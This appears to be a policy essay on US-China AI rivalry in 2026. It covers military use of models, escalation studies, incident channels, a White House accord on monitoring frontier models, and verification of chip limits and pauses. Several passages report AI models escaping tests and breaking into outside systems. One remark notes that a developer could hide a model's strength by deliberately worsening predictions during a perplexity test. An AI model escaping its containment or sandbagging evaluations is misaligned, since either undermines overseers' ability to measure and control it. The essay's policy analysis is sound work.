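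The Pentagon was reasonably concerned that a commander might discover during a battle that a supplier had decided the mission broke its terms, or had changed a model in a way that stopped it working. Pirate Wires reported that an update had crippled AI systems at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, and had increased the administration's fears about who controls the technology. Elected governments also have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights.

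But "any lawful use" only settles who decides how a model is used, and the model may still not be good enough for every lawful use. A developer often knows more than its customers about where its model fails. Albergotti reported that language models were still a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. A developer's limit on autonomous weapons can therefore be a warning that the model isn't good enough, as well as a moral objection. To overrule such warnings, the Pentagon needs to do its own testing, which the same strategy is meant to speed up.

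One company's safety terms have little effect on what an army does when other companies are ready to take its place as supplier. Other suppliers may also learn from the dispute to ask for fewer limits. A law that applied the same limits to every supplier would remove that pressure, because a supplier would no longer lose the contract to a rival by insisting on them.

### How models advise in a crisis

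Armed forces might also ask models whether to escalate a conflict. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) have tested the advice models give in two studies. Two of the researchers, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan, summarize the studies in CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*.

The first study, conducted with the data company Scale AI, gave models realistic foreign policy choices about escalation, intervention and cooperation, and collected 66,473 data points. Alibaba's Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time. Two American models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, were about as escalatory, and DeepSeek came next. Some models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, Britain or France than when advising Russia or China.

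The second study compared seven American and Chinese models in nuclear crises. DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time. DeepSeek and Qwen chose to threaten a nuclear attack without carrying one out about 20% of the time, more often than the other models. They were also the most likely to recommend that a country acquire nuclear weapons, and CSIS reports that this difference was statistically significant.

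In the first study, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both American, behaved much like Qwen2, which gives little support to the idea that Chinese models are especially aggressive. The nuclear results show a clearer difference, but even that test is a poor guide to what would happen in a war. All three models date from 2024, and later ones may answer very differently.

A high rate of escalation isn't always a sign of bad judgment. A model choosing at random between two options would escalate half the time, and a threat can sometimes prevent a war. To judge the advice, researchers would need to compare it with what experienced officials would choose in the same situations and test how people use it. A commander might ignore a reckless suggestion, ask for alternatives or instruct the model to be cautious. An army would probably adapt a model with its own data and instructions before relying on it,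 which could make the model safer or more dangerous.

Differences in how a model treats each country may matter more than its average rate of escalation. A Chinese officer might ask a model what the United States would do next. If the model tends to predict that Western countries will escalate, the officer could think American intentions are more aggressive than they are. An American officer using the same model could get the same bad advice, because the bias is in the model.

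### What is known about China's army

There is much less public evidence about Chinese military use of AI. The CSIS tests show how Chinese models answer questions, but they do not establish whether Chinese commanders consult them. The CNAS report *Red Lines* found that slow responses and high energy use had so far kept the leading Chinese models out of wide military use. Anthropic linked a Claude user to Chinese military research institutions, which shows that researchers are experimenting with such tools, but not that combat units rely on them.

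CSET found misgivings among Chinese defense experts much like those of the American critics. It published its report in 2024, before the war with Iran, so these misgivings can't be a reaction to Minab. We also can't predict from them what commanders will do. Experts may publish such warnings because their army is moving too fast, or because they want more money for testing.

China's army also hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it has had far fewer chances to learn how its systems fail in combat. That could make its commanders more cautious, or leave them unaware of problems that the Americans have already found. There is no public evidence so far that Minab has made China more careful, such as stricter tests in military contracts or a delay to a system that the army had planned to field.

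## Do failures lead the two governments to cooperate or to race harder?

A serious failure might make an agreement easier by convincing both governments that they face a common danger. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and within a year they had set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a treaty on warning each other about nuclear accidents.

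But a failure can also give each side a reason to blame the other. The Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in May 1960, and a summit in Paris collapsed about two weeks later. In AI, a government could point to its rival's dangerous models as a reason to get further ahead. In 2026, American officials pursued both cooperation and a bigger lead, sometimes in the same week.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

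The Shenzhen meeting in November was the third between Trump and Xi in 2026. Reuters' reporting on AI at the July talks described an argument over distillation. At the Washington summit in September, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the talks aren't only about machines smarter than people.) CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

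The channel could help when an accident looks like an attack. If an American model broke into Chinese systems, Washington could explain at once instead of waiting for Beijing to trace the break-in. Beijing might not believe the explanation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Still, an early warning would be more believable than an explanation given after China had traced the break-in.

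The public statements don't explain who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. It is also unclear which incidents are serious enough to report. A government can't report an incident it doesn't know about, so each government would need its own companies to report quickly. In July, Hugging Face announced the attack on its servers five days before OpenAI publicly took responsibility. The other government also has to answer, and China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

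Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) in ChinaTechNews. After the meeting, he announced an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement, one saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and another saying that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

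The narrower version would require almost nothing of either country, because no government is likely to let a machine start a war. The broader version would cover individual strikes, but even that might not have saved the school in Minab, where a human reportedly approved the target. The idea also predates the failures of 2026, since Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

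### Competition continued

On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that the new restrictions would test the improvement in relations.

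AI failures probably weren't the main reason for the new restrictions. The United States had been limiting chip sales since 2022, and a spying scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia had recently increased the pressure. But Bessent used a safety failure to argue for racing. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computers. A larger American lead might help defenders find flaws first, but it wouldn't stop anyone from using a Chinese model they had already downloaded.

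Trump's position was much the same in both months. In September he agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

The summer's failures probably helped to put an incident channel on the agenda, since it is designed for the kind of accident that OpenAI had just had. But the two leaders were also trying to improve relations for other reasons, including trade, and might have agreed to talk about AI anyway. Neither government has announced anything that would make it delay a model, give up a chip or let in an inspector. So the evidence from 2026 supports a weak version of the hopeful prediction, that failures make rivals more willing to talk, but not yet the stronger version, that failures make them slow down.

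### Beijing's case for safety

Xi has presented China as the country that wants cooperation. According to China's account of the September talks, he told Trump that they could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). In Shenzhen, he urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). The new international AI organization he promoted in Shanghai in July is part of the same effort.

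That November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay says frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, might threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

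American skeptics suspect that such talk serves China's interests. Vice President JD Vance made a broad version of this argument in Paris in February 2025, when he warned that authoritarian governments use technology partnerships to get inside other countries' information infrastructure. A narrower version is that the trailing country gains whenever the leader slows down.

Both motives are plausible, and a government can believe a warning that also benefits it. Qiushi's main readers are party officials, so the essay is harder to dismiss as propaganda for foreigners than a speech at a summit. The best-known escapes of 2026 also involved American models, which gives Chinese officials reason to worry about what American companies might do next. But one essay isn't a policy, and China has an interest in drawing attention to American accidents.

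China would give better evidence of sincerity by committing to give up some advantage, for example by letting foreign inspectors count its chips or stopping its companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models. The same test applies to the United States, whose officials also describe policies that preserve the country's lead as safety measures.

### Promises by American companies

On September 29, 2026, three days after Xi returned to Beijing, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

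1. Monitoring of each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry. Companies should also make sure that their models don't break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether this monitoring works and whether staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

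The terms respond closely to what had gone wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed tests in which models reached outside systems, including four cases involving Anthropic's Claude. The outside auditor may be the most valuable part, because an internal team can't do much if executives ignore it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into other systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

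But the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though its text leaves open making the measures law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei called it "a start". No Chinese company signed, so the accord doesn't apply to DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai.

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

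They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of four means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Stronger models score lower. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 with the company's own figures and offered to work together. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories toward kinds of training that it doesn't measure well.

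This proposal doesn't yet bind anyone in either country. If only American companies adopted it, they would reach each limit first and have to wait while Chinese companies caught up. Including China would remove that problem, but someone would then have to test unreleased Chinese models. A developer could also hide a model's strength by making its predictions slightly worse during the test.

### When it pays to make a rival safer

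The two-country game from earlier shows how a country can gain from sharing its safety methods. Suppose both countries are going Fast. The first has a 10% risk of causing a disaster, and its rival, with worse methods, has a 20% risk. They avoid disaster 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time, so each has an expected payoff of 0.72 × 70 = 50.4. If the first country shares its methods and the rival's risk also falls to 10%, each country's expected payoff rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 70 = 56.7, so the first country gains by helping its rival.

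A government that shares safety methods could still end up worse off if they also improved the rival's AI. If both risks are 10%, sharing still benefits it as long as the rival's chance of winning, initially 50%, stays below about 63%.

Sharing safety methods can also backfire if only the danger was keeping the rival from going Fast. Suppose the rival's risk is 40% instead of 20%. The rival then does best by staying Safe, and the first country's expected payoff from going Fast alone is 84.6. If shared methods cut the rival's risk to 10%, the rival goes Fast too. The first country's expected payoff drops to 56.7, and the overall chance of disaster rises from 10% to 19%. So the case for helping is strongest when the rival would go Fast anyway.

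The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined a real version of this choice in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), a study of why countries sometimes help rivals secure their nuclear weapons and sometimes refuse. In the early 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union know about permissive action links, locks that stop a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. They did so because a Soviet weapon in the hands of a rogue officer would have threatened Americans too. In the 1990s, the United States turned down a Chinese request for help with similar technology, partly because it feared revealing too much about its own weapons.

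Ding's explanation is based on the technology's complexity. A country can share a simple safety idea in a speech or a paper, and the rival can build its own version. For a complex system, specialists may have to work together for a long time and pass on unwritten knowledge. That takes trust and gives both sides more chances to learn each other's secrets.

AI makes this harder because some safety methods also improve the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and then helped to make chatbots useful enough to sell. A rough division of what the two countries could share looks like this:

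| Information | How it could make the rival safer | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that a model has escaped | Prevents a mistaken retaliation | Little beyond embarrassment |
| How to isolate tests and monitor agents | Fewer escapes | Some details of the developer's own defenses |
| Description of a failure after its repair | Lets the rival check its own models | A few clues about how the model works |
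| Exact questions from a biological weapons test | Better tests | Dangerous knowledge, and a way to train models to pass |
| Training methods that make models obey instructions | More reliable models | More useful models |
| Jailbreaks that still work | Almost nothing | A way to misuse the owner's models |
| Weights and training code | Almost nothing | The model itself |

The first three are reasonably safe to share, and the last two are not. The two governments would need to decide case by case whether to share the test questions and training methods. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices could work if the two sides explained how they run tests but kept the most dangerous questions private. A warning about an escape would also be simple enough to send without the close contact that worries governments.

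### What inspectors would count

A promise to slow down is much harder to keep than a promise to share warnings, because each country would want proof that the other had slowed too. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can see an algorithm. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) describes an agreement in which countries would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, and track new chips from the factory. Devices on the chips would help show whether anyone was using the chips for a banned run.

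This is feasible partly because most AI computing power sits in a fairly small number of large data centers, and very few factories make the best chips. Smuggled chips are harder to find, and military sites are even harder to check, because a country with no secret data center must prove it has none without opening its bases to a rival. If the monitoring devices proved untrustworthy, countries could switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm they were off, but they would lose the income from running existing models.

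The limit also has to take effect before a dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. A country that copied the weights could never prove that it had deleted every copy.

Counting chips becomes less useful as researchers find more efficient methods. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the slowest rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only about 370 in three years. An agreement that lasts for years would therefore probably have to restrict some research as well.

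*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how inspectors could check compliance with limits on AI research. About half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 took no more computing power to develop than eight high-end chips could supply. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small. However, ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and a country that ran large tests would be easier to catch.

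Scher lists 28 possible measures. Some rely on people, such as rewards and asylum for whistleblowers. Probably at most tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview many of them, though interviews would become much less useful if AI systems did most of the research. Other measures resemble existing practice, such as the inspectors that American regulators have stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could also read a company's code and report only violations, which would protect the company's other secrets.

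Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, so they have a reason to look for ways to make a halt work. But Scher admits that some of the 28 measures aren't ready and that some may turn out to be undesirable.

### Why a pause could run out

Even perfect counting might not make an agreement last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind, and is separate from Gan's earlier model of racing laboratories. During the pause, both countries stop making their AI systems more capable but continue safety research. Their computing power still doubles every six months because they keep building data centers to serve customers.

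If the follower cheated at the start of a pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. This is longer than the six-month gap between them because the follower gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader, and there is less to learn as it gets closer. If it began cheating after a year, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have more computing power for secret research. The visible gap stays the same, but the leader has less time to discover the cheating and respond as the pause goes on.

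Gan then assigns invented payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats and succeeds, and 0.6 if it pauses while the other cheats. If the other side catches a cheater in time, both end up in an open race, worth 1.0. If the chance of catching a cheater is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. Once q reaches about 32%, cheating is worth no more than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement, so inspectors don't have to be nearly certain of catching a cheater.

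But they have to catch the cheater before it catches up, so they must inspect more intensively as the catch-up time shrinks. At the start of the pause, enough monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 0.86. Each gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so it is willing to accept that reduction. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months and the reduction reaches the full 1.5. From then on, neither country would voluntarily accept enough monitoring.

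Changing one assumption at a time can move that date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart its research | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
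| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't start |

Halving the cost of monitoring is therefore enough for nearly all of the planned 36-month pause. After month 31.8, a cheater wouldn't have time to catch up before both countries restarted. Verified safety research also helps by making the pause more valuable, so each country has more to lose by cheating and will pay more for inspections.

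The exact months are not very reliable. Gan acknowledges that the payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative, and the modeled follower is probably weaker than China. The follower's own research, excluding what it learns from the leader, equals what 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce. If that figure rises to about 18% and the follower still starts six months behind, the pause can hold only until month 2.5 at the original monitoring cost. The example may also exaggerate the reward for cheating. A follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but after restarting as planned, the leader would still be first to build AI better than top human experts in every field.

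The general result is more believable than the dates, because a country with more chips could catch up faster after breaking an agreement. Gan assumes that computing power grows at a fixed rate, but negotiators could also limit the number of new chips. Catch-up time would then shrink more slowly, although better algorithms would still shorten it and the limit would mean serving fewer customers.

Gan leaves out another drawback of inspections, which is that the access inspectors need can also reveal military secrets. This is partly why arms control agreements are rare. Cheaper monitoring would help more if it also revealed less. For example, a device could report whether a chip is training a large model without revealing what the model is for. American and Chinese engineers could test such devices on ordinary commercial chips before their governments agreed to any pause.
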